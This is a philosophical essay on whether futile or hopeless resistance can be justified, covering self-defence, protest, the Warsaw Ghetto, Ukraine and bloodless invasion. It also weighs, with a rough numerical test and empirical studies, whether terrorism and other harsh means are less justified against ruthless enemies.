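Steinhoff's other example is meant to cover such cases. A man has thrown Sally to the ground and is forcing a knife towards her chest. He has decided that the knife must enter exactly twenty seconds after she fell. She grips his wrist with all her strength, but he pushes harder to keep to his schedule, so she does not delay the knife at all. Steinhoff thinks it absurd to deny that she is defending herself, even if she knows that her efforts make no difference.

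He is probably right about the word "defend", but that does not settle much. Flanigan observes that people also defend chess titles and philosophical claims, and are not permitted to hurt anyone to do so. Sally's grip barely harms her attacker anyway. If she could blind him, again without delaying the knife, a critic would ask what purpose the blinding served. Steinhoff answers that she has a right to resist even if resisting serves no further purpose. If a purpose is required, he adds, she may feel better for hurting her attacker, or she may be collecting early part of the compensation he will owe her.

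Steinhoff keeps a necessity requirement to make defenders take fair precautions against hurting innocent people by mistake. He does not base it on the attacker's rights.

Øverland also looks to the attacker's position rather than the victim's. He holds that a culpable aggressor has a reduced claim to protection, so a victim needs much less reason to hurt him than to hurt anyone else. In a passage Steinhoff quotes, Øverland allows a victim to kill several culpable aggressors in vain "for whatever comfort it brings".

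Flanigan objects that losing a right against being harmed does not make the harm justified, and that a small satisfaction is a poor reason for killing someone. Benbaji and Statman (2021), in *Against Moral Taint*, argue that such views lead to unacceptable results in other cases. They think a victim needs a threatened interest of her own to justify using force, and they consider her honour the best candidate when she cannot save her life.

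So a critic can ask Øverland for a better reason than comfort, and ask Statman to explain why honour needs violence. But Øverland's point about the attacker holds even if comfort is too weak a reason. If a ghetto fighter's last grenade would kill an SS officer and a passing child, the hopelessness of the uprising counts heavily against throwing it. If the grenade would kill only the officer, that hopelessness counts for very little. The fighter's motives and odds are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether a blameless person dies for nothing.

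### Resistance as protest

Flanigan thinks the mistake in the argument was to treat futile resistance as a kind of defence. In his view it is a protest against a wrong that the victim can neither accept nor prevent. His example is Frederick Douglass, who as a young slave fought Edward Covey, who had a reputation for breaking slaves. Covey asked whether he meant to keep resisting, and Douglass replied that he did, "come what might". Covey never beat him again, but Douglass could not count on that, and Flanigan argues that Douglass would have been just as justified if Covey had won.

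On Flanigan's account, a protest of this kind is justified when it is the fitting response to a wrong, as thanks are to a kindness. It must be directed at those responsible, proportionate, and adequate. Adequacy sets a minimum for how forceful a protest must be, unlike necessity, which limits how much harm a defender may do. A muttered "no" expresses rejection, but it is too weak a response to genocide. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification*, reprinted by Philosophy News, applies this to the Warsaw Ghetto, where the threat of extermination called for a response even though nobody could avert it, and only something as forceful as armed revolt was adequate.

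This avoids the more offensive half of Hereth's dilemma. Just as nobody has to give thanks for every kindness, a victim who stays still to avoid further injury has not failed in a duty or lost her honour.

Peaceful protest is more of a problem for Flanigan, because Gandhi's Salt March and the marches from Selma to Montgomery seem to have been fully adequate responses to grave wrongs. If so, violence again looks gratuitous. He replies that non-violence often burdens the protester more than fighting would. Where it doesn't, he suggests that it is a gracious response, offering the wrongdoer love he hasn't earned and isn't owed. This does not fit all his own examples, since Bobby Sands, who died on hunger strike in a British prison, was not obviously offering anyone love.

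Timing is another difficulty. Bowen and Kimberly Ferzan have argued against Frowe that, if a victim may use force to defend her standing, it is unclear why she may not do so after the attack. The same question arises for protest. Rejecting a wrong may be just as fitting a year later, but few people would let a victim track down her attacker then and break his wrist. If the permission ends when the attack does, resistance seems to have more in common with defence than Flanigan allows.

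*Justifying Futile Climate Resistance* (Lai and Flanigan, 2026) extends the theory to activists who have concluded that climate disaster is inevitable. If they are right, they cannot justify the harms and burdens they impose on other people by what they will achieve. Lai and Flanigan argue that the activists' resistance, even if violent, can still be a fitting protest against serious disregard for other people's lives. They require such resistance to be correctly directed, of an appropriate type, proportionate and adequate.

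Resistance in the ghetto is clearly directed at the right people, since the soldiers under fire have come to kill. The people stuck behind a blocked road, however, have each contributed very little to global warming, and one of them may be trying to reach a hospital. Flanigan's earlier paper allows people to direct a protest against the police at their fellow citizens only if those citizens are partly liable for what the police did. So even a theory that doesn't require a reasonable chance of success gives victims less freedom to resist when the people harmed are less responsible for the wrong.

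### Bigger bullies

Lang worries that the condition favours the bigger bully. It also seems to give aggressors a reason to grow so strong that opposing them would be wrong as well as unwise.

He nevertheless keeps the condition for states, because a government that resists a vastly stronger neighbour risks the lives of its soldiers and civilians, and a country that loses badly may find it harder to rebuild a political community afterwards. By contrast, a cornered man who punches someone twice his size risks only his own injury, and onlookers may well cheer him. Lang adds that an aggressor cannot be trusted to spare civilians just because the laws of war require it.

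An invader's ruthlessness does not always make hopeless resistance easier to justify, because it can make fighting worse as well as surrender. People whom an invader would massacre anyway lose little by resisting. Another ruthless invader may be content to rule but burn ten villages for every convoy that partisans attack. His reprisals make resistance far more dangerous for people who never took part in it. Those villagers have a stronger complaint against a futile ambush than they would have had under a milder occupier.

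An adversary's ruthlessness loosens the requirement that resistance have a reasonable chance of success only if it narrows the difference between what he will do to people who resist and what he will do to people who submit. In the Warsaw Ghetto that difference had almost disappeared, because the Germans intended to kill those who submitted too.

### "Your territory, or your lives"

The difference is widest in what philosophers call the problem of bloodless invasion. Here the ruler who wants tribute promises to kill nobody if the small country opens its gates. Steinhoff's *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense* describes David Rodin as holding that the state must surrender if such an offer is credible. The problem does not depend on the odds, because even if the country were certain to win, fighting would take lives that it could have saved by giving in.

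Lang distrusts such promises and adds that a country that gives in will find the invader harder to resist later. He compares the invader to a stranger who moves into your house and promises to be a peaceful housemate unless you resist. He thinks the sort of person who makes a conditional threat is reason enough not to trust it.

A ruler who wants a share of every harvest needs living farmers, so he may keep a promise to spare those who surrender out of self-interest. But he will keep it only as long as that interest lasts. The country's leaders should therefore count some risk of massacre when they consider surrender. They are not entitled to treat massacre as certain and then call any resistance, however bloody, a fight for survival.

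The country also loses its independence. Lang doubts that a man may kill to be able to vote in a single election, but a dictator who abolishes elections takes the vote from everyone permanently. Ukraine's population of roughly 40 million does not settle the matter, because it increases both the amount of freedom at stake and the number of people who could die defending it. Lang puts more weight on the self-respect that people lose under lasting domination. He says "It's hard to say" whether permanent subjugation is worth a war to prevent, and he acknowledges that philosophers have no formula for deciding.

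He concludes that Ukraine had good reason in principle to resist Russia, but that independence cannot make up for every other kind of loss. The leaders of an invaded country should also ask whether their people want to fight, provided they have told them the truth about the odds.

### What would have counted as success in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week. Foreign governments offered to evacuate President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who answered that he needed "ammunition, not a ride". Neilsen argues that the revisionists' reading of the success condition implies that Ukraine should not have fought. When she wrote in March 2023, Ukraine still held its capital and was retaking territory.

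Neilsen's account suggests that Ukraine improved its chances by resisting, although a defender of the condition could argue that the experts were mistaken and those chances had been reasonable all along. By then the United States had committed about $75 billion in aid and other countries had sent tanks, much of it because Ukrainians had shown that they would fight. A country's chances depend partly on whether it resists, since resistance can bring in allies who would have given no help to a country that surrendered. A forecast that leaves this out will be too pessimistic, though relying on one that assumes allies will come may get a great many people killed.

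Neilsen also suggests that success should include more than victory. A country might succeed by keeping most of its independence, or by fighting the invader to a stalemate, as in Korea, where the fighting ended in an armistice. It might also succeed by weakening the invader, strengthening the alliances against him, or showing other would-be conquerors that invasion harms the invader. She recognizes the danger that if almost anything counts as success, a government can always claim success afterwards.

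Some of these aims are much better than others. A government can announce in advance that it is fighting to survive as a state, and it will be plain if it fails. Survival also benefits the country whose people are dying. Deterring later aggressors mostly benefits other countries, and it is hard to know whether a crushed resistance would deter them, because the next conqueror may conclude either that invasion brings heavy losses or that it works.

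Weakening an invader is an especially doubtful aim when the invader is ruthless. Neilsen thinks that Vladimir Putin was betting that foreigners would overestimate how much he cared about Russian lives. If she is right, killing Russian soldiers put less pressure on him than it would have on a ruler who minded losing them. The harm fell on the conscripts he was sending to the front with little training.

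Neilsen's more radical proposal is to drop the condition from the decision to go to war. Frowe compares a hopeless war to an act of self-defence that endangers bystanders. Neilsen answers that a country's civilians are not bystanders, because the army is fighting for them, and that they should be the ones to choose whether to resist against the odds. Her answer is strong where almost everyone agrees, but a population is never unanimous, and it includes children. Rather than abandon the condition altogether, Neilsen suggests moving it to the rules for fighting. There it would forbid attacks like the one at the Nek, in the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, where commanders repeatedly sent men forward to be mown down.

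### Whose lives the condition protects

Those men, who were under orders and died for nothing, help show what the condition is for. Øverland thinks a victim may kill culpable aggressors even when the defence will fail. But he says success matters more in war than in private defence, because war normally kills innocent people and soldiers who are only slightly to blame.

The requirement that resistance have a reasonable chance of success protects a defender's own conscripts and the civilians on either side who would be killed. It also gives some protection to the enemy's conscripts, at least those who were forced to fight or lied to about the war. All of them can object to dying in a battle that will change nothing. The ruler who ordered the invasion has a much weaker objection to being harmed by hopeless resistance, because he could call off the attack and is the reason his victims have no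 hope of success.

This is why the success condition constrains a lone victim so little. If she scratches a man who is raping her, she risks only her own safety and hurts only her attacker. She still needs a reason to hurt him, and philosophers disagree about whether that reason is honour, protest or simply a right to resist. Whichever it is, it only has to outweigh his claim not to be harmed, which his attack has weakened. Proportionality still limits what she may do to him.

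The ghetto fighters were in nearly the same position. They had chosen to fight, and the soldiers they shot at had come to deport them to their deaths. The uprising could bring the other inhabitants little harm beyond what the Germans already planned for them. If the Germans had meant to kill only those who fought and let the rest live, the fighters would have needed a much better reason to fight.

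A bully therefore gains no immunity by being strong. His strength matters because resisting him takes more of other people's lives, and those people may refuse to be sacrificed. The small country's leaders could let volunteers hold a mountain pass against the ruler who wants tribute, provided he would not take revenge on the villages behind it. It would be much harder for them to justify sending unwilling farmers to die beside the volunteers.

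## Why harsh means may be least justified against the worst enemy

The ghetto fighter who shot a soldier needed little hope of success to be justified, but someone who bombs a market full of innocent people needs both a grave threat and a good chance that the bomb will avert it. A more ruthless enemy poses a graver threat, but he may also be harder to stop this way, because a ruler who does not care how many shoppers die will not change his policy to save them. If the chance of success falls far enough, a defender has less justification for bombing the market against the most ruthless enemy than against a milder one.

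### Smilansky on terrorism

The argument comes from the debate about terrorism, the clearest case of harming innocent people for a political end. In *Terrorism, Justification, and Illusion* (*Ethics*, 2004), Smilansky examines the campaigns of al-Qaeda, Palestinian groups, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. He concludes that none of them was justified.

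Smilansky does not condemn terrorism in every possible case. Brooks (2023), who reprints the article in *The Global Justice Reader*, describes him as holding that terrorism is justified only in response to a clear and present danger. *Can terrorism ever be justified?* (Richters, 2012), an undergraduate essay that cites the article by page, reports that Smilansky thinks the case for Palestinian terrorism fails because the Palestinians had feasible alternatives. It adds that he allows that terrorism might be justified where a group faces genocide, as in Rwanda in 1994.

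Richters doubts that terrorism would have prevented that genocide, which seems reasonable. The extremists who organised the killing murdered Hutu opponents as well as Tutsi, so a threat to Hutu civilians would probably not have deterred them. The genocide ended when a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front, defeated the government's forces.

Rwanda therefore meets Smilansky's demand for an extreme danger, but terrorism looks almost useless there. The IRA's enemy, a parliamentary democracy, was easier to pressure but threatened nothing like genocide. The claim that harsh means work least well against the most ruthless enemies is a reconstruction, and neither Brooks nor Richters reports Smilansky as making it. It comes from combining his demand for a grave danger with a demand for likely success, and considering what happens to each as the enemy gets worse.

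### "Either ineffective or pointless"

In a 2012 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan discussed a film about Carlos the Jackal, a terrorist of the 1970s who supposedly turned to violence because his enemies understood no other language. Caplan observed that Carlos succeeded at all only because the Western democracies he attacked had so many scruples. They would not hold suspects without solid evidence or target suspects' families, and they gave in when he threatened to kill hostages. If they had been as bad as he said, they would have let the hostages die and tortured his associates.

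Caplan concludes that terrorism is "either ineffective or pointless". It is ineffective against governments with few scruples, which answer "Do your worst" and start making arrests. Against governments with many scruples it is pointless, because appealing to their consciences on television works at least as well. Peaceful appeals also deny a hesitant government an excuse to bend its own rules. Richters reports that Walzer had already made similar claims, arguing that liberal democracies leave other strategies open and that terrorism never works against totalitarian states.

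The claim about scrupulous governments is the weaker of the two. A government may care a great deal about its own citizens and very little about the people it rules abroad. Those people could plead on television for years without effect, while a few bombs in the capital might change the government's mind. One of Caplan's readers cited the Zionist attacks on the British in Palestine, which he thought persuaded Britain to leave a place it did not much want to keep. Historians can argue about whether the attacks had that effect, but the example shows how a government can ignore appeals and still respond to violence.

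So it matters whose suffering the enemy is willing to accept. His willingness to harm the defender's people makes defeat worse, while his willingness to let his own people be harmed makes threats against them useless. An enemy can have the first without the second. A government that massacres foreigners but panics over losses at home is as dangerous as any, but it can still be pressured. The reconstructed argument applies in full only to an enemy who is callous toward both the defender's people and his own.

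This may help explain why some philosophers find terrorism by the African National Congress (ANC) easier to justify than terrorism by the groups Smilansky examined. *On Terrorism and Lost Rationality* (2006) holds that the ANC's armed struggle against apartheid was possibly justifiable, while the terrorism of Hamas and al-Qaeda was not. The South African government was brutal to the black majority, but it had to answer to white voters.

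Caplan also assumes that terrorists want concessions. Several of his readers replied that some terrorists want a brutal response because it brings them recruits and foreign sympathy, and that a ruthless government is more likely to respond brutally. Cassam (2024), in *Can Terrorism Ever Be Morally Justified?*, finds this aim in the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Osama bin Laden hoped would make America overreact and so increase support for al-Qaeda. Cassam denies that provoking a reaction has any moral worth of its own. It can only be a step towards a further political goal, which must itself be worthy. A defender has an extra reason to reject provocation, since it works by getting the enemy to hurt the people he says he is protecting.

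Revenge is another aim that a callous enemy cannot easily prevent a defender from achieving. Cassam quotes Louise Richardson as saying that terrorists "need rely only on themselves to get revenge". But revenge does not prevent the harm that was supposed to justify breaking the restraint.

### A test with three quantities

A rough formula makes it easier to see how the gravity of the threat and the chance of success pull against each other. Let *S* be the harm that the defender hopes to avert. Let *G* be the chance of averting it if he breaks the rule, minus the chance of averting it by the best means that keeps the rule. Let *K* be the harm that the breach does to innocent people, weighted upwards because killing someone is worse than failing to save him. A breach passes the test only if

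*G* × *S* ≥ *K*.

Suppose a bombing would kill 50 innocent people and each of their deaths counts five times as much as a death the defender fails to prevent. Then *K* is 250. The weight of five is as arbitrary as Nagel's figure of fifty, and the argument does not depend on it.

A milder enemy threatens to kill 1,000 people, and the bombing would raise the chance of stopping him by 0.30. The product is 300, so the bombing passes. A ruthless enemy threatens to kill 10,000 people, but because he is indifferent to the bombing, it would raise the chance of stopping him by only 0.02. The stakes are ten times higher but the added chance is one-fifteenth as large, so the product falls to 200 and the bombing fails.

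The general claim therefore depends on how fast the added chance, *G*, falls as the stakes, *S*, rise. If the stakes double, the added chance must fall by more than half before the breach becomes harder to justify, and nothing guarantees that it will. The argument is more secure at the far end of the scale, because the stakes stop rising once the enemy intends to kill the whole population. Further callousness then adds nothing to *S* but can still reduce *G* to zero.

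Retaliation affects the other side of the formula. Suppose that the bombing would raise the chance of stopping the ruthless enemy by 0.03 instead of 0.02. The product is now 300, which is enough. But suppose also that he would shoot 100 prisoners in revenge, while a milder enemy might shoot none. Even if each of these deaths counts only once, because he would do the killing, the total harm rises to 350, and 300 is no longer enough.

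Escalation can remove the benefit. If a defender uses poison gas, an enemy with qualms may hesitate for weeks before doing the same, perhaps long enough to decide a battle, but one without qualms that already has gas can reply the next morning. The defender then has no advantage, and civilians on both sides face gas attacks. *G* may even be negative. *Can Terrorism be Justified?* (Kapitan, 2011) notes that terrorism tends to backfire by making enemies more numerous and more determined. If an attack makes defeat more likely, higher stakes strengthen the case against it.

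A breach must pass the test to be justified, but absolutists would deny that passing is enough. Walzer would reject bombing the milder enemy, even though that bombing scores 300, unless there were a supreme emergency. The formula mainly captures what someone defending terrorism by its results must show. According to Primoratz in *The Morality of Terrorism*, they must show that the terrorists will achieve their aim, that the aim is worth the harm, and that no less objectionable means would achieve it.

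### How small a chance is enough

The formula has a serious defect. Because it multiplies the size of the threat by the chance of success, a large enough threat can make up for almost any odds against success. If an enemy threatened ten million people, the formula would allow a defender to kill 50 innocent people for a one in 40,000 chance of stopping him. Most people would regard this as a reckless waste of 50 lives.

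Cassam's own test, MODAL (motives, objectives, destructiveness, alternatives, likelihood of success), uses five conditions rather than multiplication. An act of terrorism is justified only if its motives are at least acceptable, its objectives are morally worthy, it does as little damage as the objectives allow, no realistic alternative exists, and it is likely to succeed. Cassam does not say that meeting all five conditions is always enough. A campaign that meets them might still be wrong, for instance because of disastrous unintended consequences.

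Cassam requires that success be likely, however much is at stake. Neither one chance in 40,000 nor one in fifty is likely success, so the ruthless enemy's market would stay off limits whatever the size of the threat. This strengthens the reconstructed argument. If the defender must have some minimum chance of success, a breach is wrong when the enemy's callousness pushes the defender's chances below that minimum, however terrible the enemy's victory would be. Cassam softens this result by adding that acts can meet his conditions to a greater or lesser degree, but he does not say how to weigh an excellent objective against poor odds.

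His main example is a terrorist campaign that could have prevented the Holocaust. He says it would be counterintuitive to insist that such a campaign was unjustified, which is hard to deny. But the example doesn't resolve the difficulty, because it assumes that the campaign would have worked, and the argument about ruthless enemies gives a reason to doubt that. A regime determined to exterminate a people, even though this greatly harmed its own war effort, was unlikely to stop because someone had bombed German cafés.

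Requiring a minimum chance of success also protects defenders from their own bad estimates. An error of one percentage point in *G* changes the product by 100 when 10,000 lives are at stake, but by only 10 when 1,000 are. The formula is therefore most sensitive to error when the enemy is most frightening. In the example, harsh means fail the test at 2 per cent and pass it at 3. No war cabinet or resistance committee can tell those figures apart, and frightened people are likely to pick the one that lets them act, so anyone using the formula would need a wide margin of safety.

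### When restraint fails faster

The test depends on how much more likely harsh means are to succeed than gentler ones. The main reply to the argument is that an adversary's ruthlessness may reduce harsh means' chance of success and still make them more useful, because it reduces gentler means' chance even more.

Suppose that harsh means have a 0.50 chance of stopping a milder enemy and the best restrained option has a 0.40 chance, so harsh means add 0.10. Against a ruthless enemy, the chance from harsh means falls to 0.20, but the chance from the restrained option falls to 0.01, so the added chance rises to 0.19. With the same stakes as before, the breach scores 100 against the milder enemy, which is too little to justify it. Against the ruthless enemy it scores 1,900, which is far more than enough, even though harsh means are less than half as likely to work.

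Peaceful protest might collapse in this way. Caplan's televised appeal needs a broadcaster that the government does not control and an audience that can punish the government for what it sees. One of his readers mentioned Harry Turtledove's story "The Last Article", in which Gandhi leads a non-violent campaign against Nazi occupiers and they shoot him. When people object that peaceful methods have already failed, Caplan asks, "Failed compared to what?" That is a good question, but it applies equally to his own claim that terrorism fails against ruthless regimes, since a method that nearly always fails may still be better than one that always fails.

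According to Richters, Coady thinks the slogan that terrorism works and nothing else does can be true even if terrorism doesn't win a struggle by itself. Terrorism needs only to make a contribution that nothing else could make. Richters suggests that the bombings in Algiers, which began in 1956, partly did so by influencing public opinion about French rule in Algeria. In the formula, such a contribution counts towards *G* even if other methods contribute more.

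The reply has two limits. The added chance of success cannot exceed the total chance that harsh means will work. If bombing the market has only a 0.02 chance of stopping the ruthless enemy, *G* cannot exceed 0.02, even when every alternative is hopeless. A defender who shows that nothing else works must therefore also show that harsh means have some chance of working. Kapitan asks whether terrorism could be justified as "the only means available" to an end of overriding importance. To be a means to that end, it must have some prospect of achieving it.

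The formula also uses the best restrained option available, which is often not peaceful protest. The small country can fight the invader's army within the rules, hide its people, smuggle them across the border or ask for foreign help. Mines still destroy the tanks of a ruler who ignores protest. The reply succeeds only if his ruthlessness makes all of these options ineffective while the harsh one still works. That can happen to a minority with no army, surrounded by a state that wants to kill it, but it is less common in a war between two states.

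### Coercing an enemy and disabling him

The case for harsh means against a ruthless enemy depends on how those means are supposed to work. A defender coerces an enemy by making his present course more painful so that he chooses another, and disables him by taking away his ability to carry on. Only coercion requires the enemy to care about what the defender threatens.

Most philosophers define terrorism as a form of coercion. Kapitan reports a distinction between its primary targets, usually governments, which terrorists want to influence, and its secondary targets, the civilians they attack to do so. The attack puts pressure on a government only if someone in it cares about the civilians or fears people who do. Cato Unbound's *Will the Real Straw Man Please Stand Up?* (2010) describes the same logic in economic sanctions and strategic bombing, where harming a population is meant to make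 its government change its behavior.

Harsh means might work even against a callous ruler, because he needs other people to collect his taxes and command his regiments, and they may care about things that he does not. A bombing campaign might frighten his generals into removing him. But if he is known to kill the families of plotters, his generals have more to fear from plotting than from the bombing.

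Disabling works differently. Suppose the small country could try to stop an invasion by blowing up a dam and flooding the valley the tanks must cross, which would drown 50 farmers. *K* is again 250. The flood can sink the tanks whether or not their commander cares about the farmers, so it adds the same chance of success, say 0.20, against either invader. If the ruler who wants tribute would kill 1,000 people, the product is 200, which is less than *K*, and the country may not break the dam. If the other ruler would massacre 10,000, the product is 2,000, well above *K*. Here a worse enemy makes the breach easier to justify, much as supporters of the argument from higher stakes say.

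A ruthless ruler can still reduce the effect of the attack by making prisoners build a causeway, or by sending conscripts across on foot and accepting that many will drown. These measures might halve the added chance, but the stakes would still make up for the loss unless the measures cut that chance by seven-eighths, to 0.025.

A ruthless enemy therefore mostly makes it easier to justify breaches that physically hinder his forces, such as flooding a valley to stop an army or seizing a neutral harbour to keep him out of it. Deliberate attacks on civilians seldom qualify, because armies seldom depend on civilians to keep moving. The rules usually already allow attacks on the things armies do depend on, such as fuel depots. Cherwell's plan to bomb working-class housing is hard to classify. Workers who lose their homes build fewer aircraft, even if their government has no pity for them. But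 if the purpose was to break German morale, the plan relied on Nazi leaders to respond to their people's misery, or on the people to force them to.

One of Caplan's readers predicted in May 2012 that terrorists would overthrow the Syrian government within two years, which would have been a counterexample to the claim that terrorism fails against regimes with few scruples. The government did not fall until December 2024. The rebels who overthrew it included a group that Western governments had listed as terrorist, but they won by capturing cities until they reached Damascus. The president lost the means to resist them rather than yielding to pressure.

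### Paradox, or bad news

Smilansky has spent much of his career on moral results that look absurd but may be true. One group concerns what he calls Teflon immorality, which he defines in *Why Moral Paradoxes Matter* (2013) as ongoing, unchecked wrongdoing by people who cannot be punished and often persist in it. He thinks most of the reasons wrongdoers get away with it, such as a dictator having more guns, are important in practice but of no philosophical interest. Sometimes, however, wrongdoing goes unchecked because of an oddity in morality itself. His latest book, *Paradoxical Ethics* (2026), devotes a whole part to the subject.

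The ruthless enemy seems to fit this idea, although applying it to him is again a reconstruction. Because he is indifferent to his people, attacking them is useless and therefore wrong. A defender with a conscience thus loses that option because of the enemy's vice.

But the enemy gains very little from this. The defender may still attack the enemy's army and, if the ruler commands it, the ruler himself, since neither can claim the protection that civilians have. The weapon the defender gives up would not have worked even for a defender with no conscience, so the enemy is not saved by the defender's conscience. His escape, like that of the dictator who has more guns, is the kind of case that Smilansky considers philosophically uninteresting.

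A paradox, on the usual definition, is an argument that seems valid, starts from attractive premises and ends in an absurd or contradictory conclusion. A reviewer of Smilansky's earlier book, *Ten Moral Paradoxes*, complains that almost any interesting philosophical problem gives rise to a paradox on this definition. R. M. Sainsbury, who has written a standard introduction to the subject, grades paradoxes from one to ten by how deeply they challenge what people believe. The claim that harsh means may be least justified against the worst enemy deserves a low mark, because nobody finds the same pattern absurd in medicine, even though people expect a worse enemy to justify harsher measures. A surgeon may amputate a leg to stop a cancer from spreading. If a more aggressive cancer has already spread throughout the body, she should leave the leg alone. Amputation is less justified for the worse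 disease because it would not help the patient.

The comparison is unwelcome for a people facing extermination, because a desperate measure may be impermissible for them as well as hopeless. The test's implication for the milder enemy is more disturbing. In the numerical example, the defender may bomb a market if the enemy government cares about its people, but not if it doesn't. Shoppers become permissible targets because their rulers would grieve for them. This would be hard to explain to the shoppers, who have done nothing to make it fair.

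Walzer's threshold of supreme emergency rules out many of these cases, since a government humane enough to give in when its civilians are bombed will seldom pose so terrible a threat. The remaining cases involve an enemy who is brutal abroad but cares about his own people. His civilians would be at greater risk than those of a ruler who despises everyone equally, because attacking them would be more likely to make him give in.

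A government can lower that risk while still caring about its people. Caplan's democracies rewarded Carlos because they paid for hostages, and they could have refused while still grieving for those who died. An attack on civilians is useless when their government is certain not to give in, and a humane government can provide that certainty too if it has a settled policy of refusing. It would have to keep to the policy even when the hostages were its own citizens and their families were on television.

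## What the evidence says about harsh means and ruthless opponents

The argument about ruthless enemies depends on the factual premise that harsh means work less well against them than against milder enemies. The main reply depends on the premise that restrained means lose even more of their effectiveness. Political scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence relevant to both premises, but they have rarely measured ruthlessness itself. They usually sort governments by how democratic they are or by whether they used violence against protesters, and neither reliably indicates how much suffering a ruler will accept. Many also compare violent campaigns with nonviolent ones, which is different from comparing harsh means with restrained ones, because a rebel who attacks only soldiers uses violence but still respects noncombatant immunity.

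### How often terrorism works

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) compared what 28 groups said they wanted with what they got. These were all the groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. They had 42 aims and achieved three, a success rate of 7 per cent. In the three successes, Hezbollah drove foreign peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of part of Sri Lanka from 1990. Abrahms's scoring was generous, because he counted partial successes as successes and credited terrorism even where something else, such as a peace process, might have helped.

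Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers mostly attacked military targets. The groups that mainly attacked civilians had 28 of the 42 aims and achieved none of them. Abrahms thinks this is because a government whose citizens die in bus bombings concludes that the bombers want to destroy its whole society, even if they are asking only for a province. The government therefore sees no point in giving them the province.

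The contrast between the two kinds of group rests on only two successful organisations. It also depends on setting aside four "limited successes", which Abrahms counts as neither success nor failure. Counting them as successes raises the overall rate to 17 per cent, and three of the four belong to groups that mainly attacked civilians: al-Qaeda, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The list also omits groups that won and disbanded before 2001, such as the Zionist groups that attacked the British in Palestine.

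Robert Pape had found a much higher success rate for suicide terrorism, linking six of eleven campaigns between 1980 and 2003 to significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape counted minor concessions as victories, including Israel's release of one Hamas leader from prison.

Others have replied to Abrahms. In 2007, William Rose and Rysia Murphy pointed to the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish voters changed their government after the attack, and the new one withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq, although its leader had promised to do so before the bombings. Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) found that governments in African civil wars were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions. These findings are compatible with Abrahms's, because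 a group may use terrorism to gain negotiations and still not get the state it was fighting for.

### Where terrorists attack

If terrorism works better against governments with scruples, terrorists should prefer to attack them. Eubank and Weinberg (2001), in *Terrorism and Democracy*, used a database of 2,989 international terrorist incidents from 1980 to 1987 and a classification of 159 governments into five types. Attacks were most common in stable democracies, though there were only 28 of them, and least common in the 39 absolutist states, which tried to control nearly every part of life.

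One objection is that democracies have open borders, so foreigners can easily settle their quarrels there. Eubank and Weinberg answer that the attackers and victims were also more likely to be citizens of stable democracies than of any other type of state. But their database covers international terrorism, so it omits most domestic attacks. An absolutist government can also keep an attack out of the newspapers, and therefore out of a database.

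Abrahms disputes the pattern. In another article, whose abstract appears on ExpertFile, he found that illiberal countries suffered a disproportionate share of terrorist incidents and deaths. His data also did not support the belief that liberal constraints make democracies easier to coerce. This directly challenges Caplan's view that terrorists succeed at all only because their targets are scrupulous.

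Even if Eubank and Weinberg are right about the pattern, it shows at most where terrorists expect to do well or find it easiest to operate. They may still fail to achieve their aims there.

### Protest against violent regimes

The best-known evidence on restrained means comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it had a visible effect and its aim came about within two years of its end. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

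When a regime responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were still about six times as likely as violent ones to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that soldiers who would readily shoot at guerrillas may refuse to shoot at an unarmed crowd. If so, a ruler's indifference to suffering matters less, as long as his soldiers do not share it. Nonviolent campaigns were far more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces stopped obeying orders. But Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant evidence that nonviolent methods made such disobedience more likely, which weakens their explanation.

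Their results for democracy support the reply that restraint fails faster than violence. They scored each government from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Each extra point raised a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by 23 per cent, but a violent campaign's by only 7 per cent. These increases compound, so against a government ten points more autocratic, nonviolent resistance would keep about an eighth of its odds and armed resistance about half.

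That result looks fragile. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that grew out of the article, used fuller statistical models that also controlled for factors such as campaign size and the country's population. Dworschak (2023) reran these models in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*. In the two fullest, the democracy score made no significant difference to success, whereas violent repression cut the odds of success by more than four-fifths across nonviolent and violent campaigns combined. According to Levine's summary of the book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, crackdowns lower the chance of success but widen nonviolent campaigns' advantage over violent ones. So as opponents become harsher, nonviolent campaigns' chance of success seems to fall faster than that of violent campaigns if researchers measure harshness by autocracy, but more slowly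 if they measure it by crackdowns.

The basic comparison is also in doubt. Dworschak found that nonviolence had no significant effect in three of the book's eight main models. In the fullest model with a significant effect, adding one failed nonviolent campaign to the sample of 134 campaigns usually made the effect insignificant. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) found that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured civil resistance. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Neither critique concludes that nonviolence backfires. Dworschak thinks the results may indicate, at most, that the two methods are equally effective, which would still make nonviolence a serious alternative.

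### Orwell's doubt about Gandhi

George Orwell gave a more specific reason for doubting that restraint works against the worst regimes. In his 1949 essay "Reflections on Gandhi", he argued that Gandhi's ability to get publicity mattered more than British forbearance. Gandhi believed in "arousing the world", which requires that the world hear about the protest. Orwell could not see how Gandhi's method would work where opponents of the regime "disappear in the middle of the night". Without a free press and the right to assemble, a movement cannot appeal to foreigners, recruit members or even tell the government what it wants. He thought Russians could practise civil disobedience only if the same idea happened to occur to all of them at once.

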